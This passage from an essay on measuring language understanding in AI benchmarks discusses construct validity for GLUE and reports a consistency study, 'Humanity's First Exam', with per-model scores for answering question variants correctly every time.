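2. Build a benchmark for each task, and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task and predicts real outcomes.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, and check that it correlates with other abilities as the network says it should.
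4. If it does not, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Nobody drew such a network for GLUE. A network for language understanding might include the predictions that scores on inference, paraphrase and reading comprehension rise together, that scores on grammar judgments follow them more loosely, and that arithmetic scores hardly follow them at all. Test results could then contradict those predictions. Without a network, no pattern of GLUE scores could count against the claim that the benchmark measures general language understanding, which is a good reason not to treat any pattern as strong support for it.

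It is hard to decide where the network should come from. Freiesleben would start with an established theory of human abilities, because people understand words such as "reasoning" in the sense they use for each other. But the researchers who reported "Artificial General Ability" had first tried to group a leaderboard's tasks by that same theory, and Kearns says they could not get an acceptable fit. Kearns thinks it is misguided to carry over whole theories from human psychology.

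Freiesleben accepts that the network may need to change for language models. But when scores and theory conflict, he would usually doubt the benchmark first, and a researcher who always did that could protect any theory from the evidence. His paper is a philosophical argument with no new data. It contributes a way for scores to count against the claim of understanding. It will not satisfy someone who agrees with Bender and Koller, because in their view correlations between text-only tests are still only about form.

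### Right once and right every time

A person who understands a question can usually answer it again the next day, or with the names changed. GLUE's average does not test this consistency, because each system answers each item only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for it in November. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

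Each model answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of all answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance that four tries at each of a family's four questions, 16 answers in all, are every one of them right. For a single question it is

P = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c is the number of right answers out of six and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, then C(5, 4) = 5 and C(6, 4) = 15, so P is one third. Multiplying P over the four questions gives the family's score. One slip on one question is therefore enough to cut a family's score from 100% to 33%.

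The table shows five of the models. The last column is the strict score on the 18 families about reasoning and language.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right every time | Right every time, reasoning and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 79.6% |
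| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 52.2% |

The usual score supports the comparison claim quite well, since both measures rank the models in nearly the same order. But it is a poor guide to the size of the differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right.

Some of that widening is arithmetic. If a model that is right 97.8% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time, so its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

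Predicting how a model will do on reworded questions is about the smallest extrapolation from its test score, and even the best models sometimes failed those questions. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, which suggests that models usually had the skill but applied it unreliably. The variants were not always equally hard, though, since in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

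The exam is weaker evidence of understanding than its title suggests. Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong, and kept a question family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. People still got 90.8% of the final original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores. No person answered the same question several times, so there is no human consistency figure to compare with the models'.

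Very little of the exam is about language, either. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Only 18 families cover reasoning and language, so the top score of 88.9% amounts to 16 families. Just three families test whether a model grasps implied meaning.

The errors that matter most for language were less common. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail the question had changed. BERT made a similar mistake on HANS.
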